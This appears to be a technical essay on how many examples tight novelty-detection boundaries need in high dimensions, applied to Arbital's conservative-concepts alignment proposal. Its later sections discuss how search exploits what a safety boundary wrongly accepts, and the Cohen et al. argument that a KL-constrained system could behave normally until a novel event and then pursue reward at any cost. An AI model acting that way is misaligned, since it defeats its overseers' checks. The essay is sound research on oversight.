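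Held-out normal examples measure coverage well in any number of dimensions. They cannot measure tightness, because none of them lands in the surplus volume.

### The smallest box around the data

The simplest boundary is the smallest box that contains all the examples and has sides parallel to the axes. In d dimensions, it is described by only 2d numbers, the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. Suppose we want, with probability at least 1 − δ, the box to miss at most a share ε of normal cases.

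1. For each of the 2d sides, mark off an outer strip that holds a share ε/(2d) of normal cases. For the upper side of the first coordinate, this strip contains the cases with the highest values of that coordinate.
2. If at least one example lands in every strip, the box reaches into all of them. A normal case outside the box must then lie in one of the strips, and together these hold at most 2d × ε/(2d) = ε.
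3. All n examples avoid a given strip with probability $(1 - \varepsilon/(2d))^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon/(2d)}$.
4. The probability that they avoid at least one of the strips is at most 2d times as large. Setting this to δ and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{2d}{\varepsilon} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta}$$

Lecture notes from Tel Aviv University give this proof for a rectangle, whose four sides give (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples, or 351 when ε = δ = 0.05. For the same ε and δ, the general formula gives about 2,400 examples in 10 dimensions, 33,000 in 100 and 424,000 in 1,000, so the number grows only slightly faster than d.

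The formula is also conservative. A new normal point has a higher first coordinate than all n examples with probability 1/(n + 1), and the same probability applies to each of the box's 2d sides. The box therefore misses at most 2d/(n + 1) of normal cases on average. In 100 dimensions, about 4,000 examples bring this limit down to 5%.

None of this depends on the shape of the data, but how tightly the boundary fits does. If the normal region is itself a box, the smallest box around the examples always lies inside it, as UT Austin's *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* notes for rectangles. A detector that uses this smallest box as its boundary therefore accepts nothing outside the normal region.

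If the normal region is a ball in 20 dimensions, the box approaches the cube around the ball as examples accumulate, and that cube has about 40 million times the ball's volume. With 10,000 evenly spread examples, the box's sides are about 1.4 times the ball's radius, compared with 2 times for the cube, because few points in a ball lie far out along any one axis. The box still has about 50,000 times the ball's volume. More data would raise the coverage slightly and make the box much looser.

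For example, a point with 0.5 in all 20 coordinates lies 2.2 from the centre of a ball of radius 1, so it is far outside the ball. The box still accepts it because every coordinate is well within the range of the examples.

### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid can stretch and tilt to follow correlated coordinates. It accepts every point whose Mahalanobis distance from the centre is below a threshold. The centre takes d numbers and the symmetric matrix that sets the axes takes d(d + 1)/2, which is roughly d²/2 in total and exactly 5,150 in 100 dimensions. The ellipsoid is tight if the normal examples form a single cloud whose density is constant on each of a series of nested ellipsoids, as it is for a Gaussian.

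When a detector estimates the mean and covariance of Gaussian data and sets its threshold for 95% coverage, errors in the covariance make its ellipsoid too thin in some directions. The threshold then has to rise to restore the coverage, which makes the ellipsoid too wide in other directions. The logarithm of the ratio between its volume and the best possible volume is roughly the number of estimated parameters divided by 2n, where n is the number of examples. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, the ellipsoid has about 25 times the best possible volume with 1,000 examples, 1.4 times with 10,000 and 1.03 times with 100,000. A tight fit in d dimensions therefore needs on the order of d² examples, which is practical for 100 coordinates but less so for an image with thousands of pixels.

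More data cannot correct a boundary that has the wrong shape. If normal points fill a cube evenly in 20 dimensions, the smallest ball that covers 95% of them has about 70 times the cube's volume, and the smallest ball that contains the whole cube has about 250,000 times. If the normal points form two clusters, an ellipsoid around both also includes the gap between them.

Gao and colleagues give a guarantee that does not assume Gaussian data. Their algorithm outputs an ellipsoid, whose volume they compare with that of the smallest ball with coverage higher by a margin γ. The guarantee requires on the order of d²/γ² examples, which is 4 million for d = 100 and γ = 0.05, ignoring the unknown constant. It has little value if no small ball covers the data, such as when they form a long, thin cloud.

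### Convex hulls

A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so it has no dents, holes or gaps. The convex hull of the examples is the smallest convex region that contains them. In one dimension, it is the interval from the lowest example to the highest. If the normal region is convex, the hull never extends beyond it. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) cites a proof by Korostelev and Tsybakov that no estimator of a convex region converges at a faster rate than the hull in the worst case.

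That rate is extremely slow in high dimensions, so the hull misses most new normal points unless n is very large. In the standard example, suppose a flat surface passes through a new point x, perpendicular to the line from the origin to x. If all the examples lie on the origin's side of this surface, so does their hull, and x is outside it. Each example lies on the far side with probability about $e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2/2}$, which is $e^{-d/2}$ for a typical normal point. The hull therefore cannot contain typical points until n reaches about $e^{d/2}$. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, fewer than one new normal point in a trillion falls inside the hull.

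*Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that $e^{d/2}$ examples are also enough for Gaussian data, apart from a small change in the exponent. Below this threshold the hull contains almost no new points, and above it the hull contains almost all of them. The threshold is far higher for points spread evenly through a ball, because a typical point lies so close to the surface that very little of the ball is beyond it. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the corresponding threshold for a cube. It also proves that the number of examples needed is at least exponential in d for a broad class of symmetric distributions with a single peak.

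| Normal examples | Threshold | d = 20 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $e^{d/2}$ | 22,000 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Evenly spread in a cube | $2.14^d$ | 4 million | $10^{33}$ |
| Evenly spread in a ball | $d^{d/2}$ | $10^{13}$ | $10^{100}$ |

These theorems describe the limit of large d, so the numbers for 20 dimensions are only rough.

An older result, by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi (1988), is that if n points are spread evenly through a ball, almost certainly none of them lies in the hull of the others until n reaches about $2^{d/2}$, up to a power of d. In 100 dimensions that is around $10^{15}$. That many points is enough for some point among the n to lie inside the hull of the rest, but Bonnet and colleagues show that it takes about $d^{d/2}$ before a single new point falls inside. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun,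 2021) incorrectly gives the smaller number for a new point.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They took the 512 features that an ImageNet-trained network computes for each image, kept a few at random, and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | Training images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
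| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

They conclude that above 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull of any realistic data set. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that all test images lie outside the training hull, and that classification still involves significant extrapolation in a space of 64 features. It describes the extent of this extrapolation as limited, so a point outside the hull is not necessarily far from it.

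The test images are ordinary members of the same collections, so a detector that flagged everything outside the hull would raise a false alarm for nearly all of them. A low intrinsic dimension does not prevent this. If normal points lie on a circle, a new normal point always falls outside the hull of the examples, however many there are. The hull also contains the middle of the circle, where no normal point occurs.

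Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, criticises hull membership because it depends on how the data are represented. Points on a straight line between two examples are inside the examples' convex hull. But if two artificial neurons respond to position on that line with bell-shaped curves, plotting one neuron's response against the other's bends the line, and the same points are then outside the hull.

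Bonnasse-Gahot trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed their last 128 features with an autoencoder. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in those spaces almost all the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, about half did, and distance to the nearest training image predicted classification errors more reliably than hull membership did. These were errors on familiar kinds of image, so the experiment does not directly measure novelty detection. But a detector that relies on hull membership has the same weakness, because a point in the gap between two clusters is inside the hull and far from every example.

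### Lower bounds for learning convex regions

A method other than the hull might learn convex regions from fewer examples. The usual argument that a moderate sample is enough for boxes and ellipsoids relies on their VC dimension, the largest number of points that sets of that shape can split in every possible way. This argument does not cover convex sets, which have infinite VC dimension even in the plane because a polygon can pick out any selection of points on a circle. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) notes that infinite VC dimension does not rule out learning a set with good coverage, which is a different goal from low classification error. Showing that the learned set is also tight requires a separate argument.

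Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, provide one. They ask for a set that differs from the true convex region by at most a small share ε of its volume, given points spread evenly through the region. This takes at least

$$2^{c\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}}$$

examples for some constant c, even if the learner can also ask whether any point of its choice belongs to the region. The proof hides many small features in the region's surface.

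1. Start with a cross-polytope, the generalisation of the octahedron. In ten dimensions it has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 faces.
2. On each face, either leave the surface flat or add a low pyramid. The pyramids can be high enough to have a ninth of the polytope's volume in total if every face has one, and the shape stays convex whichever faces have them.
3. An example reveals a pyramid only by landing in it, and each pyramid has only about 1/9,200 of the polytope's volume. A small sample therefore leaves most faces undecided.
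4. Two such shapes still overlap almost completely. To make the differences large, combine many shapes into one region of higher dimension, with a separate group of coordinates for each shape. The shares of overlap multiply, so the regions end up with little in common.

For a fixed ε, the construction uses groups of about √d coordinates, which puts a square root in the exponent. The bound therefore grows more slowly than the number of examples the hull needs. Goyal and Rademacher do not know of a method that matches this bound, but it rules out any method whose number of examples grows as a fixed power of d.

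Eldan (2009), in *A Polynomial Number of Random Points does not Determine the Volume*, proved that a number of random points that grows as a power of d cannot determine the volume of a convex region, even approximately. So even a user who knew that the normal region was convex and that the examples were spread evenly through it could not measure how loose a boundary was from that many examples.

### Balls around the examples

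In 1980, Luc Devroye and Gary Wise proposed a method that assumes almost nothing about the boundary's shape. It places a ball of radius r around every example and accepts any point inside at least one ball. This is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and threshold r. *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) adds that the accepted region is the set where a kernel density estimate with a flat, round bump is above zero. The balls can follow several clusters, a curved surface or a ring.

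The boundary becomes tight only if r shrinks as n grows, but the balls must still overlap enough to leave no gaps. According to *Boundary Estimation from Point Clouds* (2021), the accepted region converges on the true one if r goes to zero more slowly than $n^{-1/d}$. If r shrank faster, the total volume of the n balls, which is at most $nVr^d$, would go to zero. The distance to the nearest example also shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/d}$, so no realistic sample allows a small radius in 100 dimensions.

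Covering numbers show how many balls a given radius requires. The covering number of a region is the smallest number N of balls of radius r that together contain it. A unit ball has volume V and each small ball has volume $Vr^d$, so N small balls can cover it only if $N V r^d \ge V$, which means

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^d$$

Covering the unit ball with balls of radius r = 1/2 takes at least $2^d$ of them, which is 1,024 in ten dimensions and $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ in 100. Covering only 95% of the volume lowers this minimum by only 5%. The minimum also assumes the best possible placement of the centres, and random examples do worse.

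We can bound the covering number from above by choosing centres in the unit ball one at a time, each at least r from those already chosen, until no more fit. Balls of radius r around these centres cover the unit ball, since any uncovered point could have been another centre. Balls of radius r/2 around the same centres do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + r/2. Comparing volumes gives at most $(1 + 2/r)^d$ centres, or $5^d$ for r = 1/2. The covering number is thus exponential in d, even with the best arrangement of balls.

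If the data lie on a surface of intrinsic dimension $m$, the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover it grows like $(1/r)^m$ instead. Covering a flat 20-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius still takes at least a million of them.

In the standard example with 100 dimensions, the smallest region with 95% coverage is a ball of radius 11.2 around the origin. A sample of 10,000 is too small to approximate this region closely. Balls around the examples need a radius of about 11.7 to reach the same coverage, so each one is larger than the region it helps to describe. The balls overlap so little that their total volume is more than a million times that of the smallest region.

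### The cost of slack

In this example, each ball's radius is only 5% larger than the best region's, but its volume is about 130 times as large. A boundary that has the right shape but is slightly too wide has the same problem, because enlarging any shape by a fraction $s$ in every direction multiplies its volume by $(1 + s)^d$.

| Dimensions d | 1% extra radius | 10% extra radius |
|---|---|---|
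| 3 | 1.03 times the volume | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 1.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times | 14,000 times |
| 1,000 | 21,000 times | $2.5 \times 10^{41}$ times |

Keeping the volume within twice the best possible requires a radius accurate to about 0.7/d, which is 0.7% in 100 dimensions.

Small changes in coverage also change the volume greatly. In the standard example with 100 dimensions, raising the coverage from 95% to 99% widens the best ball by only 4.5% but makes its volume 82 times as large. Lowering the coverage from 95% to 90% divides the volume by 11. A user who can tolerate more false alarms therefore gets a much tighter boundary.

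The algorithm can also add slack. Finding the smallest ball that covers a chosen share of the examples is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. A simple shortcut is to try only balls centred on an example. Any two points in the smallest ball are at most two radii apart, so a ball with twice the radius, centred on any example inside it, covers every example the smallest ball does. In 100 dimensions, though, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by about $10^{30}$.

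Earlier fast methods reduced the extra radius to a fraction of order 1/ln d of the best ball's radius, and Gao and colleagues reduced it to roughly 1/√d. If the constants in these results were 1, the volume in 100 dimensions would be about 340 million times that of the best ball with the earlier methods and 14,000 times with the new one. Gao and colleagues measure success by the d-th root of the volume, which is proportional to the radius of a ball, so the 14,000-fold excess in volume would count as an excess of only about 10%.

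Measuring the surplus by volume gives every part of it equal weight, but the surplus matters only where novel points appear. A thin layer around the normal region may be harmless if every real fault lies far outside it.

### What an assumption about shape buys

A strong assumption about the region's shape keeps the number of examples low, but the boundary is tight only if the assumption is true. Weakening the assumption lets the boundary fit almost any region, but requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

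| Boundary | Tight if the normal region is | Examples needed for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | a box aligned with the axes | 33,000 for 95% coverage |
| Ellipsoid | a single elliptical cloud | 10,000 for 1.4 times the best volume, if Gaussian |
| Convex hull | convex | about $5 \times 10^{21}$, if Gaussian |
| Balls with half the region's radius | of almost any shape, once the radius can shrink further | at least $10^{30}$ |

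Between these extremes, a user can assume that the data form a few compact groups. Gao and colleagues extend their method to unions of k balls, which needs on the order of kd²/γ² examples. Ten groups therefore take about ten times as many examples as one, still far fewer than placing a ball around every example requires. This advantage depends on k staying small. If the number of balls needed to describe the region grows exponentially with d, the number of examples does too.

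## Tight boundaries around world states and plans

Arbital's essay on conservative concepts proposes drawing a tight boundary around the outcomes and plans that people have approved, so that nobody has to list every danger in advance. The sample-size results suggest an argument against relying on such a boundary.

1. A system that searches for the best option its boundary accepts will tend to find whatever the boundary wrongly accepts. The boundary therefore has to be tight everywhere, and a low error rate on typical cases is not enough.
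2. Without an assumption about the shape of the acceptable region, a tight boundary needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.
3. Descriptions of world states and plans have many dimensions, even after allowing for redundancy.
4. People can approve only a modest number of examples.

If all four premises hold, the boundary either encloses many things that nobody would approve or rejects nearly everything new. Each premise is open to dispute, and some have much better evidence than others.

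### How search magnifies a small error

Suppose one in a million of the options that a boundary accepts is harmful. A system that picks an accepted option at random does harm once in a million choices. If it compares $N$ random accepted options and takes the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of the $N$ is harmful is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$, which is 1% for 10,000 options and 63% for a million. If harmful options score higher than safe ones, the system picks a harmful option whenever there is one among the $N$. The risk stays at one in a million for any $N$ if harm and score are unrelated. The first premise therefore depends on a link between the boundary's mistakes and high scores.

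Such a link can arise when a learned model supplies the scores. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that predict the results of actions with a network called a world model, then carry out the plan with the lowest predicted cost. Let g be the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the candidate plans. The paper proves that the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2g above that of the best plan. This is because the chosen plan's true cost is at most g above its predicted cost, and the best plan's predicted cost is at least as high as the chosen plan's but at most g above its own true cost.

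For example, a model might correctly predict the costs of 999 plans, the lowest of which is 4, and predict a cost of 1 for another plan whose true cost is 9. The average error over the 1,000 plans is only 0.008, but the planner chooses the last plan, whose true cost is 5 higher than that of the best plan. Overestimating that plan's cost would have done no harm, because the planner would not have chosen it.

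In experiments by You and colleagues, prediction error on held-out data did not explain a 14-percentage-point spread in success rates between training runs. They also claim to prove that the correlation between this error and success goes to zero. Their argument shows only that a low error cannot guarantee success, so the experiments are the better evidence. One of their remedies is a penalty that grows with distance from the training data. The planner then depends on a novelty score, with all the difficulties such scores have in high dimensions.

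*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes the same mechanism but does not claim that every optimised plan leaves the training data. The volume inside a boundary is only a rough measure of the danger, because a boundary with very little surplus volume can still admit a disastrous plan that scores highly.

### Counting states with 40 features

A very simple description of the world might consist of 40 yes-or-no features, such as whether a door is locked or a person is in the room. This gives $2^{40}$, or about $10^{12}$, possible states. Suppose people approve 10,000 of them, and the detector accepts any state that differs from an approved one in at most two features. Each approved state covers 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 states, so together they cover at most 8.21 million, fewer than one in 100,000 of the possible states.

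The table shows the effect of allowing more changes when the examples and the new states are all random combinations of features.

| Changes allowed | States around each example | New states accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 821 | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 102,091 | 0.09% |
| 6 | 4.6 million | 4% |
| 8 | 100 million | 60% |
| 9 | 374 million | 97% |

To accept most new states, the detector has to ignore differences in up to eight of the 40 features, but ignoring even two is unsafe. Suppose one feature records whether some food is poisonous, and the food is safe in every example. Of the 821 states that differ from a given example in at most two features, 40 have poisonous food. One of these differs only in the poison feature, and the other 39 differ in one other feature as well. A detector that ignores up to two differences would therefore accept these 40 states while still rejecting most new ones.

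Covering every state to within two changes would take at least 1.3 billion examples, and approving them at one minute each would take about 11,000 working years. Approving ten thousand examples at five minutes each would take about five months of full-time work, so the fourth premise is plausible. Records of past behaviour are much more plentiful, but they show what people did, which is not always what they would approve.

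Structure in the features can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If the 40 features form eight independent blocks of five, each block has only 32 patterns. About 270 random examples then have a 95% chance of including all 256 patterns across the blocks, and with 10,000 examples each pattern appears about 300 times.

However, a detector that checks each block separately cannot detect a new combination of familiar patterns. If 16 of each block's 32 patterns appear in the approved examples, the detector accepts $16^8$, or 4.3 billion, states, and people have seen fewer than one in 400,000 of them. One block might record that a robot arm is moving at full speed, and another that a person is within its reach. If each pattern appears in some approved example, the detector accepts a state that contains both, even if no approved example does.

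Checking the blocks in pairs would catch this. If all patterns are equally common, the 28 pairs have 28,672 joint patterns, and 10,000 random examples miss only about two of them. But the same examples contain only 26% of the joint patterns for groups of three blocks. Checking the blocks in threes therefore can't distinguish a danger that requires three ingredients from the many harmless combinations that have not appeared yet.

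### The length of a plan

Every step of a plan adds dimensions. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tests a planner whose actions have two coordinates, so a 10-step plan has 20 coordinates and a 20-step plan has 40. For a robot with six joints, a 20-step plan has 120 coordinates. Covering the same region with balls of half the radius around approved plans would then take about $2^{120}$, or $10^{36}$, times as many examples.

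Judging each step separately avoids this growth, but false alarms accumulate. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of normal steps, independently, it accepts 36% of normal plans with 20 steps and 0.6% of those with 100. To accept 95% of the 20-step plans, it has to lower its false-alarm rate to about 0.26% per step, which means accepting more unusual steps. Judging steps separately also misses plans whose steps are all familiar but come in a dangerous order, such as starting a machine before closing its guard.

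### Simplicity as well as conservatism

These counts leave out simplicity, but the proposal requires a conservative concept to be simple as well as narrow. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example on Arbital, an AI system sees five burritos and five other objects, then has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. If the programmers add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, the system may learn to avoid that poison but not ricin or radioactive iodine. A narrow concept could exclude all three, even if nobody had thought of them, because none of the positive examples contained them.

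In the 40-feature model, a simple rule has this effect by requiring any feature that is the same in all the approved examples to stay the same. With five examples, it would reject about 70% of harmless new states if the other features are random, because some of those features would match across all five by chance. With 20 examples, it would almost never reject a harmless state for this reason. The rule excludes poison without any negative examples, provided that poison is a recorded feature.

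A simple acceptable region can even remove the exponential growth. Suppose b bits can specify the region, and the examples are spread evenly over it. The learner considers all $2^b$ rules of that length and picks the one that accepts the fewest states while including all n examples.

1. A rule that leaves out more than a share ε of the region includes all n examples with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
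2. The probability that any such rule does so is at most $2^b e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this to δ gives $n = (b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$.
3. The correct rule is one of the candidates, so the chosen rule accepts no more states than it does. If the chosen rule misses at most a share ε of the region, its surplus is also at most ε of the region's size.

A 100-bit rule with ε = 1% and δ = 5% can be learned from about 7,200 examples, however many features there are. This is the best reply to the second premise, but it does not answer the first. If the region contains a billion states, a surplus of 1% is ten million wrongly accepted states, any of which a search could find. The calculation also assumes that the examples cover the region evenly, including its rare corners. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to specify which outcomes are acceptable, or in what language the description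 would be short. Arbital itself warns that strong optimisation might find dangerous instances even within a simple and conservative concept.

### The dimensions a planner can reach

The third premise may be wrong if states and plans have a low intrinsic dimension. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) studied simulated robots controlled by a neural network trained to choose an action in each state. They proved that, for an idealised network and a deterministic world, the states reached within a short time lie close to a manifold of at most 2a + 1 dimensions, where a is the number of coordinates in an action. For a simulated cheetah with six joints, the limit is 13, however many coordinates describe its state. TwoNN estimates for four simulated tasks stayed below the limit, though this is a lenient test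 because TwoNN tends to underestimate higher dimensions.

A planner has more freedom than these policies. Tiwari and colleagues also tested a toy system with up to ten coordinates and a single control. The states that their network policies reached had an estimated dimension of at most three, but freely chosen control values over time can drive the same system to any state. A low dimension measured on approved behaviour may therefore describe the policies that produced the examples, while a planner can leave their manifold in many other directions.

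Another reply to the third premise is that a network can learn the few features that matter and ignore the rest. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) linked training states that were near neighbours in a learned space, and measured the distance to a goal along these links instead of in a straight line. For the most distant goals, success rose from 27% to 95% in one task and from 81% to 100% in another. This supports the idea that familiar states form a curved surface of low dimension. The planner used the links only to reach a goal, so the result does not show that it would recognise a harmful state.

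Learned features can also hide the danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a world model had no training images of a car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted state resembled the training data, so a detector that scored only predicted states would have accepted the plan.

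Seo and colleagues instead train several networks to predict the next state, and flag a step if the networks' predictions disagree too much. The method uses the action as well as the state, so it can detect an unfamiliar step even when the predicted next state looks familiar. They set the disagreement threshold using held-out familiar trajectories, which limits false alarms but not missed novelties.

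### Constraints in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning provides some of the most direct tests of such boundaries. A system learns a policy from a fixed log of past actions and rewards, without trying anything new. It estimates how much future reward each action would bring, and the estimates are unreliable for actions unlike those in the log. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four ways of restricting the choice:

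- a density constraint keeps the probabilities of actions close to those in the log;
- a support constraint allows any action whose density under the logged policy exceeds a threshold;
- a sample constraint allows only actions in the log;
- a neighbourhood constraint allows actions within a certain distance of one in the log, like a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1.

The table gives average scores on 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots and six from mazes. Random actions score about 0 and an expert about 100.

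| Constraint | Methods tested | Walking and running | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 3 | 65 to 68 | 20 to 36 |
| Support | 3 | 39 to 76 | 24 to 60 |
| Sample | 2 | 69 | 19 to 65 |
| Neighbourhood | 1 | 80 | 74 |

The neighbourhood constraint did best, but results varied widely among support methods, which suggests that implementation matters at least as much as the type of constraint. When Mao and colleagues widened the neighbourhoods, estimated rewards rose, in some runs without limit, while actual performance first improved and then fell. With a larger region to choose from, the system found more actions whose value it overestimated, as the first premise predicts.

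They also prove that neighbourhoods of radius ε match the region of possible logged actions to within ε if the number of examples is at least of order $(\varepsilon/2)^{-d}$, ignoring logarithmic terms, where d is the number of coordinates in an action. With six joints, halving the radius therefore takes about 64 times as many examples. The theorem requires all of these examples to come from a single state. A log of continuous measurements rarely contains the same state twice, so the good results must come largely from generalising between similar states.

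The other constraints have specific weaknesses. Mao and colleagues show that a density constraint limits how far a policy can improve on the average quality of the log, even if the log contains some excellent actions. *ReFORM* (2026) considers limits on the Wasserstein distance, the average distance actions have to move to turn one distribution into another. Such a limit cannot keep actions inside the logged region, because moving them slightly outside adds very little to this distance. *LASER* (2026) adds that the strength of such penalties needs tuning for each task and dataset. In *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the penalty switches fully on or off at a density threshold, so a small error in the estimated density near the threshold can change it completely.

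These experiments support the premise about search much better than the one about dimension, because the robots have at most eight joints to control. They also measure reward rather than safety. The logs contain many poor actions that nobody approved.

### A density constraint on language models

When developers train a language model to maximise a reward, they often add a density constraint, which penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and a base model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gives little protection in new situations. A total divergence of 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) is enough to make a behaviour certain even if the base model produces it only once in 22,000 times, and 20 nats is enough for a behaviour as rare as one in 485 million.

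Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the examples and favours short ones.

1. When something happens for the first time, the examples cannot show what the people would do next.
2. One explanation that fits all the examples is that people behave as usual until this event and pursue the reward at any cost afterwards. If the event and the reward have short descriptions, this explanation is only slightly longer than the correct one, so the imitator gives it appreciable probability.
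3. The trained system can wait for such an event and spend its divergence budget on making the reward-seeking behaviour certain.

The required budget depends on the length of the descriptions, not directly on the number of examples. More data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened, which Cohen and colleagues prove is extremely slow. Their result also complicates the case for preferring short explanations, because this preference lets a learner generalise from few examples but also keeps it from ruling out simple departures in unfamiliar situations.

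They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. It played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so with a budget of 20 nats per conversation the teacher learned to say nothing. With 10 nats it often did the same. When GPT-3.5 compared conversations, it chose the original model over the 20-nat version 89% of the time and over the 10-nat version 85% of the time. The experiment used only six trained agents and a crude reward. It shows that a modest budget can permit simple behaviour that would be unlikely from any teacher, but not that the behaviour would be catastrophic.

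### Asking a person

A system that asks for help in unfamiliar cases does not need a boundary that covers every case in advance. Cohen and colleagues propose a system that imitates a person by giving each action the lowest probability it has under any sufficiently plausible explanation of that person's behaviour. These probabilities may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the person for help. With high probability, a requirement to stay close to this imitator is at least as strict as a requirement to stay close to the person.

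The cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step have a finite sum, so questions eventually become rare, but this can take a long time. If the probability of asking falls as $t^{-0.4}$, where t is the number of steps so far, the sum is finite, yet the system still asks about 6,600 questions in its first million steps. Cohen and colleagues had no practical version of the method to test.

Asking helps most when the system keeps returning to similar states, because each answer then covers many later cases. In the 40-feature example with random states, a system following the two-change rule would ask almost every time. Arbital suggests flagging only the unusual steps of a plan, such as building a burrito with nanomachines instead of buying ingredients and cooking them. The user would have fewer steps to check, but would still have to recognise any danger in them.

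### The exchange with Christiano

In comments on the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) questioned whether conservatism adds anything. He suggested that the system should consider many hypotheses about what counts as a burrito and make the object that is most probably one, rather than the most burrito-like object. Yudkowsky replied that the most probable object could still be extreme. If the positive examples were fresh and the negative ones stale, the system might make something far fresher than any real burrito. It might also find a strange object whose appearance makes people absolutely certain it is a burrito. But he accepted that considering enough hypotheses might produce conservative behaviour.

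Three days later, Christiano (2016) saw little hope for a system that has to generalise from examples alone. But if a judge, meaning a process that can identify a safe burrito given enough time, is available, he thought the learner could work out for itself how to be careful. A learner that could form the concept "definitely a burrito" could earn a high reward by making only such objects, so nobody would need to build in conservatism separately. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the system could not bypass and that would notice poisons unknown to its builders.

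Christiano answered that the crucial question was whether the judge had to be extremely powerful or only modestly more powerful than the system it judged. If the judge examines only 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as many resources on each as the producer did while increasing total resource use by only half. He thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but was not certain, and called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

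The 40-feature count supports his pessimism about examples alone. A judge changes the fourth premise because it can label the options that the search actually finds, including harmful ones, instead of spreading approvals over the whole space. But if the judge examines a random 1% of outputs, a given mistake will have occurred 100 times on average by the time the judge first sees it. That may be tolerable for a bad burrito, but the judge would have to examine an irreversible plan before the system carries it out.

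### Results from learned planners, and a missing measurement

Recent planners for robots combine world models with explicit safety checks. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes several, including one that treats the manifold of expert demonstrations as a safety barrier and corrects actions that would leave the manifold. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) puts a margin of error around each predicted movement and checks the result against physical constraints. It reports success rates of 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0% in its evaluations, with no observed violations. Its guarantee assumes the errors used to set the margin are exchangeable with those of the plans it checks. A planner that searches for unusual plans can break this assumption.

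*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* reports less reassuring results. Between a fifth and a quarter of its episodes ended in a violation, mostly after the model had flagged the plan as unsafe. The planner had no safe alternative, so better detection alone would have prevented few of these violations. With 30 episodes per configuration, a rate of 22% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

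In these systems, engineers specify most of the dangers directly, as physical constraints or labelled failures. In the alignment proposal, the dangers would have to be inferred from approved examples. There appears to be no published measurement of the effective dimensionality of realistic plans, such as plans for running a company's computer network or a chemical plant, or of how many approved examples a tight boundary around them would require. The intrinsic dimensions measured for images and text do not answer these questions, because they describe existing collections, and a planner can propose plans that nobody has recorded.
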